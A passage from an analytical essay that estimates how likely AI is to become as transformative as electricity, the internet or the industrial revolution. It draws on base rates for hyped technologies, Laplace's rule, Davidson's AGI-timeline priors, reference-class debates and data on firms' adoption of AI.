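Promoters made equally grand claims for nanotechnology, fuel cells and blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). The Clinton administration launched its nanotechnology programme in 2000 with a report subtitled *Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution*. In *The Hydrogen Economy* (2002), Jeremy Rifkin predicted that hydrogen and fuel cells would redistribute power around the world. The next year President Bush told Congress that the first car of a child born that day could run on hydrogen. Very few of those children, now 23, drive a hydrogen car. Don and Alex Tapscott published *Blockchain Revolution* in 2016.

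The Picturephone, high-temperature superconductors, home 3D printing and the metaverse came with similarly large promises, bringing the total to ten technologies. Computers and the internet, which succeeded, also had prominent early promoters. Experts had predicted since about 1950 that computers would change people's lives, and in 1993 the Clinton administration predicted that a national information network would forever change how people live and work. So two of the twelve technologies, or 17%, came to matter as much as electricity or the internet.

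Nanotechnology, fuel cells, blockchain and the metaverse may still become transformative. Without those four, the rate is two in eight, or 25%. If all four eventually succeeded, it would be six in twelve, or 50%.

None of these figures is a proper base rate, because the twelve are the technologies that people still remember in 2026, not a cohort. The full list is surely longer, though nobody seems sure by how much, and most of the missing entries are probably dull disappointments. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, suggested as future research gathering the technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920, keeping those that seemed highly ambitious at the time, and calculating what percentage of the predictions came true.

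Until someone does that, we can only make a rough calculation. If credible people proposed one technology a year as the next great one throughout the twentieth century, and all five successes were among those 100 proposals, the success rate was 5%. At three proposals a year it would be under 2%, and at one every three years it would be 15%. Judging by old magazines, one a year seems about right, but that is a guess. If only the car, the computer and the internet match electricity, the 5% falls to 3%.

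### What a count of zero can show

None of the twelve has changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so the observed rate is 0%. Two standard calculations give more useful figures.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the past N days. The share of successes so far is 100%, which is far too confident an estimate after three days. Laplace began by treating every possible value of the daily chance as equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives (N + 1)/(N + 2), the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For s successes in n cases, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all n cases failed, it gives 1/(n + 2), the form that Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) applies to AI.

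The other calculation finds how high the true rate could be before a run of failures became very surprising. If each technology has a chance p of success, the probability that n independent technologies all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases this is 5.8%, and for 200 it is 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in one's head.)

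| Cases | Successes | Observed share | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 17% | 21% | 44% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The choice of which technologies to count can largely determine the estimated rate. If none of 50 serious candidates matched the industrial revolution, Laplace's estimate of the rate is 2%. Adding 150 entries like corporate blogging lowers it to 0.5%, though we have learned nothing new about the serious candidates. Counting only the dozen most famous names raises it to 7%.

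With only twelve cases, the 7% comes almost entirely from the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds to the data. The rule gives any untested class of technology a 50% chance, which is too high for a claim this large. The upper bound avoids this problem but assumes that the cases are independent. Technologies from the same period of optimism are not independent, so the true bound is somewhat higher than 6%.

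For claims on the scale of the industrial revolution, a reference class of 50 is more sensible than one of 200, because credible people don't make such claims several times a year. That suggests a base rate of about 2%, though the record is consistent with rates up to 6% or a little more. For technologies on the scale of electricity or the internet, the base rate is roughly 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 15%. These rates are for technologies that people promoted as transformative, and they don't take into account what AI has done.

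### Davidson's estimate

Davidson, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, got around the missing denominator by counting years of research instead of technologies. He estimated the chance that researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Such programs would be the strongest candidate for a technology that matches the industrial revolution.

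He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and afterwards heard only how much labour and computing power was going into it and that nobody had yet built AGI. The probability this person should give to AGI is a prior, meaning the probability of a claim before any evidence about the particular case, so it leaves out progress in AI since 1956.

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After 64 failed years up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson thinks these estimates are far too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year, so it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years, and ambitious research rarely goes that fast. The estimates also depend on the length of a trial, so the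 91% becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

His remedy is to replace the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Call it 1/N. In the version he prefers, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is 1/(N + n). The chance that another m years also fail is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, the formula gives a 95.8% chance (363/379) of no AGI by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%.

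The result depends almost entirely on N. Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose it, and he warns that all the arguments he draws from them are fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
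| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. He acknowledges that the list includes only successes, and his conservative estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for that. The best data are on the mathematical conjectures, because a project called AI Impacts checked how long they took to resolve, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

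The closest thing to a base rate for candidate technologies comes from those under development in 2020. Davidson assumes that scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies that year, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. That is under 5% per technology per decade, or under 2.5% if he expects only 0.25, as on his stricter view. These figures are his expectations rather than counts, and he puts very little weight on them, but they are roughly in line with the 2% and 5% above.

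Davidson chose a first-trial probability of about 1/300 and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. That range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. He then redefined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in research labour or in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so more trials fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimate rose to 8% for labour and 15% for computing power. His final estimate, which combines the three versions and gives some weight to AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

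Davidson also worked out what would happen if AGI had still not arrived by 2025. The 8% for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

Researchers' failure to deliver the AI they have promised since the 1950s is only a weak reason to doubt it if the project was expected to take centuries. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364. Someone who thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is well below 5% must have thought it extremely hard to begin with.

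### Objections to Davidson's method

Davidson acknowledges several weaknesses in his method. He assumes the same chance of success every year, which surely isn't right, and he ignores how close researchers are to their goal, which many people would consider the most important evidence. He also concedes that the near-term figures are too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. A slightly easier definition of AGI might leave his figures unchanged, because his judgements about the reference classes are too vague to reflect the difference.

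A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the prior "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that governs all later ones. Nobody ran a trial in 1956 that could have produced AGI, but Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over time. He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

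That defence applies to the shape of the curve but not its height, which depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson says that someone could reasonably choose a value three times higher or lower than his, perhaps more. He also chose his value knowing that nobody had built AGI by 2020. If that led him to choose a lower value, as it may have, the failure is counted twice, because the formula also lowers the probability to account for it.

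The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while others scatter them and force readers to dig. In the published version, Davidson's summary identifies the first-trial probability as the input that affects the result most. His reasoning for setting it at 1/300 is much harder to follow because it is spread over several supplementary documents.

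On its own, the 8% figure also looks much firmer than it is, because it doesn't show how little anyone knows. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but after ten heads in a row, the second person should change their estimate far more. The range from 1% to 18% conveys some of this uncertainty.

### Is hype itself evidence?

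Hype may well be evidence that a technology will become transformative, and promoters sometimes argue that so many clever people can't all be excited about nothing. To test this, we would need to compare how often hyped and unhyped technologies become transformative. We can't make that comparison from the counts above, which cover only hyped technologies.

The table sorts 1,000 imaginary new technologies by whether they were hyped and whether they became transformative on the scale of electricity or the internet. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

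| | Became transformative | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped early | 5 (such as computers and the internet) | 95 (such as the Picturephone and the Segway) |
| Hardly hyped | 1 (perhaps the shipping container) | 899 (most new products) |

In this example, 5% of the hyped technologies became transformative, against about 0.1% of the others. Hype is therefore strong evidence that a technology will be transformative. Five of the six transformative technologies (83%) had early hype, compared with 95 of the 994 others (just under 10%), so early hype was nearly nine times as common among the transformative ones. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. Yet 95% of the hyped technologies did not become transformative, because transformative technologies are so rare. Promoters and sceptics can both be right about hype, as long as the promoters don't claim that it makes success probable.

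The real likelihood ratio depends on how many important technologies arrive without hype. Mullany found several that never appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies charts, including x86 virtualization, which lets one ordinary server do the work of several separate computers, and NoSQL databases, which store data without the fixed tables of older systems. Both became standard at companies that run large websites and cloud services.

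They don't belong among the transformative technologies in the table, because neither has had nearly as large an effect as electricity. They changed how companies run their computers, much as "agent-centric I&O" might. Mullany's examples show that Gartner's analysts can miss important technologies in their own field, which is some reason to think that the press could miss something larger. The shipping container is a better example of a large change that drew little early attention. It went to sea in 1956 with little public excitement and went on to reorganise world trade. But it is hard to think of many others, and the press would probably soon notice a technology with effects as large as the internet's.

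A hyped technology can succeed later than its promoters expect. *Timing Technology*, an essay on the forecasts of MIT's Media Lab, describes how the lab's visionaries kept returning to the idea of a pocket-sized computer, but smartphones did not take off until the mid-2000s. Most of the rewards went to Apple and Google, which came late, while General Magic, an early company with the same vision, got none.

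Hype may also help to cause success by attracting money and engineers. If so, it raises a technology's chances even when the people who started the hype had no special knowledge. But this can't be the main explanation, since blockchain and the metaverse also attracted plenty of money and engineers.

The 5% rate already accounts for hype, because it covers technologies that credible people promoted as the next great one. A forecaster who starts from 5% for AI and then raises it because of the excitement counts that excitement twice. To justify a higher estimate, they would need evidence that sets AI apart from other heavily promoted technologies, such as more use or revenue than those had at the same stage.

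## Which past technologies should AI be compared with?

Perhaps 5% of the technologies that credible people promoted as the next great one have matched the impact of electricity or the internet, and perhaps 2% have matched that of the industrial revolution. Those rates are a guide to AI only if AI belongs in the same group, which people on several sides of the debate deny. Some compare AI with religious prophecies, some with electricity, and some with the AI projects that collapsed in earlier decades. The choice matters a great deal because the success rates of these groups range from 0% to 100%.

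Choosing which past technologies to compare with AI raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 book on probability, where he pointed out that one event can belong to many classes, each with a different probability. A marathon runner who smokes has one life expectancy as a runner and another as a smoker. An insurer could look up the life expectancy of runners who smoke, but nobody has a long list of past technologies that resemble AI in every way that matters.

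### Prophecies of a new world

The lowest estimate comes from *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer taw (2010). The post groups belief in the singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman AI, with every earlier belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, that class is huge and has a success rate of 0%.

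Whether the rate is zero depends on what counts as a new world. In 1791 the English physician Erasmus Darwin published a poem predicting that steam would soon drive barges and carriages, and carry people through the air. He was right about the barges and carriages, and steam helped to make a new world. When commenters pointed to great changes of the past, taw answered that they had been slow and gradual. But the industrial revolution was slow and gradual too, so excluding slow changes would exclude it and make the rate 0% by definition. Predictions of the end of the world raise a different problem, since nobody would be left to record one that came true.

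taw had a second class, of predictions that rest on technology nobody is close to having, and put its success rate only slightly above zero. That was a fair description of most claims about AI in 2010. It no longer fits the claim that AI will stay in use, or the claim that AI will matter as much as the internet, because both are now about products that people already have.

The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry, each of which made the world economy grow much faster. He extrapolated that after the next such change the economy might double every week or two. Because he picked only cases that transformed the economy, his comparison can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to do the same, though it may help someone imagine what a third transformation would look like.

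Larks, a commenter on taw's post, suggested looking at twenty-year periods since 1800. In nearly all of them, somebody had good reasons to expect a break with the past, such as coal running out, but the economy kept growing at 2–3% a year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this method would have missed nuclear weapons, powered flight and computers. Larks replied that none of those had changed the long-run growth rate.

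That reply is a strong point against claims that AI will match the industrial revolution, because those are claims about growth, but it doesn't count against the claim that AI will matter as much as computers did. A record that starts in 1800 also leaves out the one modern case in which the trend did break, because growth in Britain had taken off just before then. Someone in 1750 could have cited thousands of years of nearly flat living standards to predict that the next hundred years would be the same, and would have been wrong.

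### Electricity and the internet

In the best-known comparison in the current debate, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They use the word to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent, not to belittle AI. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell makes the same point, that AI is normal only by comparison with the most extraordinary claims about it. Narayanan's slides for the paper describe AI's transformative effects as unfolding "over decades".

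Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will matter as much as electricity, but reject claims that it will matter more. This comparison won't persuade readers who suspect that AI will fade, because it assumes that AI will succeed. Economists call technologies such as electricity general-purpose after they have spread through the economy, so every technology in the class succeeded. Comparing AI with electricity would be evidence that AI will last only if AI resembles the electricity of the 1880s in ways that the technologies that faded did not.

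If AI does turn out to be a general-purpose technology, past technologies of that kind give a rough estimate of how likely it is to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24 of them, or 23 without nanotechnology, which was included on the basis of a forecast. Four of the 23 (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory system), or 17%, were central to the coming of farming or of industry. Multiplying that 17% by the 5% chance that a heavily promoted technology reaches the scale of electricity gives a little under 1%, which is of the same order as the 2% estimated from a run of failures. The calculation is crude because the list is short and people would disagree about which technologies to call central.

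*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay moves from "AI's effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" to "AI is normal", and that neither step follows. This objection is logically sound. The effects of both the steam engine and the spreadsheet arrived gradually, so a slow start is weak evidence about how transformative a technology will become. But the objection doesn't show that AI is abnormal. Commenters on LessWrong, where the paper was also posted, noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had made much the same case earlier. The paper's author agreed, adding that another year of evidence had come in.

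People still dispute whether AI is a normal technology, which Thompson (2026) called the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people. They question how good these converts' evidence was if an update to one product could change their minds. The same objection would apply to people who adopt the opposite view because one product impressed them.

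### AI's own earlier waves

AI has had its own booms and busts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Programs of the time could prove theorems and solve puzzles, but they did badly on less tidy problems. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translators, and cost twice as much. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of the simple neural networks then in use, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many small units. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, link that critique to the first "AI winter", a period in the 1970s when money and interest were scarce.

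Expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules, revived AI funding in the 1980s. Some were profitable, including one that checked customers' orders and saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers that could reason. But for each new field, somebody had to interview specialists, write down their rules, and keep thousands of rules from contradicting one another. Funding fell again at the end of the decade, in another AI winter.

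In the 1990s researchers promoted software agents, programs that would act for their users online. Hyacinth Nwana warned in 1996 that an information-based organisation that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that, if anything, the companies that did invest harmed themselves.

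In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues proposed the Semantic Web, in which pages would carry labels that machines could interpret, so that software agents could schedule meetings or make purchases. Their article has over 30,000 citations, but the plan needed a great deal of careful labelling in formal languages that most developers found complex. Parts of it survive in the fact boxes beside search results and in the tags that websites add for search engines.

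Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published charts of AI's history and put them on one scale, from −10 for the coldest winter to +10 for the hottest summer. The charts show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none includes software agents or the Semantic Web. A list of AI's waves based on these charts would miss those two failures, which is survivorship bias within a single field.

Even with a complete list, the record depends on whether AI counts as one technology or several. If it is one technology, it has been through two winters and recovered from both. If each wave is a separate technology, there are four failures (the 1960s programs, expert systems, software agents and the Semantic Web) and one open case, the present wave. With no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule gives the next wave a 17% chance of success, but with such a small sample the 95% upper bound is 53%.

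Pitkäranta and Hyvönen favour counting AI techniques separately, because AI is a "shifting portfolio" of them, each with its own hype cycle. That is the better count for claims about today's products, since a company that bought expert systems in 1986 gained nothing from its purchase when neural networks took off in the 2010s. Counting AI as one technology is fairer for the claim that some kind of AI will stay in use. AI's two recoveries are irrelevant to the claim that it will match electricity, because they were recoveries of interest and funding, and neither led to an economy-wide change before the present wave.

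Counting waves separately also hides the connections between them. The neural networks that Minsky and Papert criticised are ancestors of the ones in today's chatbots, so part of what failed in the 1960s is also part of the current wave, whose outcome is still unknown. Software agents, an idea from the 1990s, have also returned. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted that business applications would "collapse" once agents took over their logic. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen see the similarity to the 1990s, but add that inflated expectations in the past prove nothing about the future, since neural networks went through several hype cycles before they succeeded.

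| Reference class | Came into wide use | Mattered as much as electricity or the internet | Matched the industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | Not counted | Not counted | 0%, on taw's count |
| Promising or hyped technologies | 20% to 70% | About 5% | About 2% |
| General-purpose technologies | 100%, by definition | Most | About 17% |
| AI's four earlier waves | None in the form promised | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
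| Farming and industry | 100%, by selection | 100%, by selection | 100%, by selection |

Of these, the promising or hyped technologies are the most useful class, because a technology can be included before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the class contains both successes and failures. General-purpose technologies don't include both, and neither do farming and industry, or the prophecies if slow changes don't count. The four waves are too small a sample.

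### When a reference class can be trusted

The case for reference classes rests partly on experiments. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who just guessed expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in an essay ten days early but handed it in one day early. They had said they usually finished one day early, so they would have made a more accurate prediction by relying on past experience.

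There is also evidence from harder questions. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament run by US intelligence, and recorded which parts of their training they used for each forecast. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasts using "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate, while those using some other parts of the training tended to be less accurate. The forecasters chose their own methods, so they may have used comparison classes mainly on easier questions. Most questions also resolved within about a year.

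Roko, another commenter on taw's post, said the method works because things that look alike often share hidden features, which determine what happens. A simple class also makes it harder to fool oneself, because a forecaster who keeps adjusting the boundary can end up with whatever class gives the answer they wanted. Roko used cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, to show how easy that adjustment is. Cryonics does badly among promises of eternal life but rather better among medical treatments that rest on a well-accepted scientific theory.

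Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He thought the method worked when a forecaster had a dozen past cases that differed from the new one no more than from each other, such as essays by the same student. He didn't think it worked for predicting the world twenty years ahead, because someone who picks one class out of a hundred has effectively picked the conclusion. He was especially wary of people who named a class and then refused to consider anything else about the particular case. He expanded on this in his own 2010 post, arguing that for AI it was better to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

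His test is a good one, and AI does better on it than he might have expected. The Segway, the Picturephone, nuclear power and high-temperature superconductors have very little in common, and AI probably differs from the Segway no more than superconductors do. AI can therefore be included in the class of heavily promoted technologies, at least when the question is whether it will reach the scale of electricity. Such a mixed class gives only a loose estimate, which is why the 5% came with a range of 2% to 15%. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against claims that AI will take over research and speed up growth, because no technology in the class ever did anything like that.

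Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objected to the term "outside view". Psychologists had used it to mean forecasting from a class of similar cases, but he found that people now used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and thought the term gave the others undeserved credibility. He cited Davidson's four classes for AI timelines as a proper use. One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it would be enough to ask what someone means. The claim that AI will fail because most hyped technologies fail is a forecast from a class only if the speaker can say which technologies are in the class and how many failed.

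When people disagree about which class of technologies to compare AI with, a commenter on taw's earlier post *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggested using the overlap of the rival classes, which is smaller and more relevant. Of the twelve famous technologies that gave a success rate of 17%, six are in computing or communications: computers, the internet, expert systems, the Picturephone, blockchain and the metaverse. Two of these six succeeded (33%), and none of the other six did. If being an information technology also doubles the chance of success for less famous cases, their 5% becomes 10%, which is still inside the range.

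This result agrees with the finding that forecasts about computing have done unusually well, but it is based on only six cases. With two successes in six, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 78%. Narrowing the sample further to information technologies that handle language or reasoning would leave almost nothing except expert systems.

### A rule that always predicts failure

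Someone who dismisses every new technology as hype will usually be right. In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote about an imaginary futurist who does this, and who could be replaced by a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting". The futurist is right 99.9% of the time but tells people nothing, because he would give the same answer about any technology. Alexander worried that people would mistake the futurist's answers for expertise. Someone who already gives an invention a 99.9% chance of failing might consult several experts, not knowing that they too dismiss everything, and raise the estimate to 99.999%, though none of the experts has examined the invention.

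The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist wouldn't even have the best record, because a proper scoring system would penalize him heavily for the exceptions. Some scoring systems would, but not all. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both.

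| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 100 a 0% chance | 0.050 | Infinite |
| Gives all 100 a 5% chance | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Gives 50% to ten that include the five successes, and 0% to the rest | 0.025 | 0.07 |

The Brier score gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who always says "never" and one who knows the base rate, while the logarithmic score gives the first an infinite penalty if any of the technologies succeeds. Under both, forecasters improve their scores much more by telling promising technologies from the rest. Mowshowitz still thought the rock was worth keeping on a forecaster's desk as a reminder not to get carried away.

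The same reasoning applies to how much weight a sceptic's verdict on AI deserves. If the sceptic would have called all 95 failures and all five successes hype, the verdict leaves AI's chance of success at 5%. If they would have called all 95 failures but only two of the successes hype, then two of the 97 technologies they dismissed succeeded, and the chance drops to about 2%. It therefore helps to know what a sceptic thought of computers and the internet at a similar stage, or at least whether they can name a technology they were wrong to doubt.

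Some critics of AI make claims about particular systems, which can be checked, instead of relying on the general pattern that hyped technologies fade. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for many separate kinds of automation, and that companies use a recurring cycle of hype to justify replacing human services with cheap substitutes. They accept that some tools, such as pattern recognition, have limited uses, and they describe chatbots as text generators that don't think.

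If Bender and Hanna are right about the label, forecasters should ask about each tool separately, much as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen would. But whether chatbots think doesn't settle how far they will change the economy, since electric motors changed it without thinking. Cheap substitutes for human services could spread very widely even if they were worse, and Bender and Hanna complain partly that such substitutes are spreading.

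### Does anything set AI apart from the technologies that faded?

People who reject the base rate for AI usually say that AI is different. Past promoters said the same of their technologies, often with reason. High-temperature superconductors worked at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen could reach, and the Picturephone had the backing of the US telephone monopoly. A forecaster who drops the base rate whenever a technology has some remarkable feature would have dropped it for almost every technology that faded.

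Ignoring every difference between AI and past technologies would be as silly as accepting every one, because the forecast would then stay the same whatever the evidence about AI. A difference should count if someone could have checked for it while the old technologies were still new, and if it was more common among those that succeeded. Several of the differences people propose for AI can be tested this way.

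Heavy spending and eminent supporters don't distinguish transformative technologies from hyped ones that faded. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, two governments paid for Concorde, and research on superconductors won a Nobel Prize. The promise of uses in every industry doesn't distinguish them either, because promoters of nanotechnology, blockchain and software agents made the same promise. Actual use in many unrelated industries might well do so, since electricity was already lighting streets, running trams and driving factory motors by 1900. Judging whether AI is used that widely requires evidence about adoption.

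Today's systems learn from examples, whereas expert systems depended on rules that people wrote by hand. This explains why expert systems stalled, and critics in the 1980s pointed out how hard it was to collect the rules. But the neural networks of the 1960s also learned from examples, and they faded because they lacked enough data and computing power. Learning became decisive only when both got cheap.

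A better criterion may be whether the main obstacle is quickly getting cheaper to overcome. The cost of computing fell for decades while computers and then the internet spread. Among the ten famous technologies that faded, perhaps two or three had a similar trend. Home 3D printers got much cheaper, but the shortage of people who could design objects did not ease as fast. Concorde's fuel and the expert interviews needed to build expert systems never became cheap. Forecasters could have checked for this trend in advance, and Albright gave it as the reason that forecasts about computing did so well.

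The price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2022, so AI seems to have the feature. That is a reason to go above 5%, but it largely overlaps with the fact that AI is an information technology, and a forecaster who has already doubled the estimate for that shouldn't double it again. Price may also no longer be the main obstacle. If AI is held back because people have to check its work, or because organisations are slow to change, cheaper models may not help much.

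The most ambitious claim about how AI differs from past technologies is that it could do the work of researchers and so speed up the invention of everything else, including better AI. No past technology did this, so the test can't be applied. Promoters of machine reasoning made similar promises in the 1960s and 1980s, but those machines couldn't do what was claimed, so their failure is little evidence about a machine that could. The claim has to rest on a causal argument. Such arguments sometimes work for unprecedented events. As Kokotajlo noted, engineers planned the first Moon landing from physics, with no earlier landings to go by.

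Predicting what a technology will do to an economy is harder than predicting whether it will work. Wise found that Americans' predictions of a technology's effects came true less often than their predictions of the technology itself. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but Prospect notes that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, went on hiring radiologists. Hinton's forecast left out the rest of a radiologist's work, which includes talking to patients and other doctors, deciding which scans to take and answering for the diagnosis.

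## How far should the evidence on AI's use and revenue move the estimate?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so forecasters have about four years of data on the use and revenue of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). The record of past technologies alone would suggest that AI has a 20% to 70% chance of coming into wide use, about a 5% chance of matching electricity or the internet, and about a 2% chance of matching the industrial revolution. The data should raise all three estimates, but by very different amounts.

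### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

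The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose half of the technologies that matched the internet had 100 million users within four years, and one in twenty of the others did. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. A forecaster who starts at 5% has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 50 to 95, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 145, or about 34%.

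| Starting probability | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 30 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (matches the industrial revolution) | 6% | 17% | 38% | 49 |
| 5% (matches electricity or the internet) | 14% | 34% | 61% | 19 |
| 20% (comes into wide use, lowest estimate) | 43% | 71% | 88% | 4 |

A ratio of 10 is strong evidence, yet it leaves a claim that began at 2% or 5% more likely false than true.

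The same fact about AI also has a different likelihood ratio for each claim. Having 100 million users is strong evidence that a technology won't vanish, because technologies that vanish rarely get that many. It is much weaker evidence that a technology will match the impact of the industrial revolution, because television, text messaging and social media all had far more users than that and none came close.

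Ratios can be multiplied only if each one reflects what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Two independent facts with ratios of 10 would have a combined ratio of 100, which raises a 5% estimate to 84%. But a technology with many users will usually have revenue too, so once a forecaster has counted the users, the revenue might have a ratio of only 2. The combined ratio is then 20, which raises 5% to 51%.

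### How many firms and workers use AI

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* argued in August 2024 that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. Shares in the leading AI companies had fallen 10% in a month, and few firms seemed to be using AI. According to EM360Tech, the argument relied on a Census Bureau finding that 4.8% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. One copy of The Economist's article has 5.1%. About the same share intended to use AI in the coming months.

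The share of firms answering yes to that question had roughly doubled to about 10% by late 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the one-year increase at 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use immediately jumped to 17%, because they could now include marketing, administration and finance. Poleg's *Firms using AI* leaves a break in its chart at that point so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth. On the new question, the share rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain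 AI future* (2026). Use grew on both questions, but the 4.8% from the old question can't be compared with the 22% from the new one.

"Easy come, easy go" has proved a poor forecast of AI use. The dip from 5.4% to 4.8% was small, and small dips are common even in technologies that keep growing. Another dip came a year later. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms employing over 250 people. Use rose over the following months, but this was measured only with the new question, so nobody knows whether the old one would have shown the same recovery. Both dips were far smaller than the Picturephone's collapse in Pittsburgh.

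The Economist also wrote that big technology companies still had to prove that AI had something to offer the real economy, and that part of its argument has held up better.

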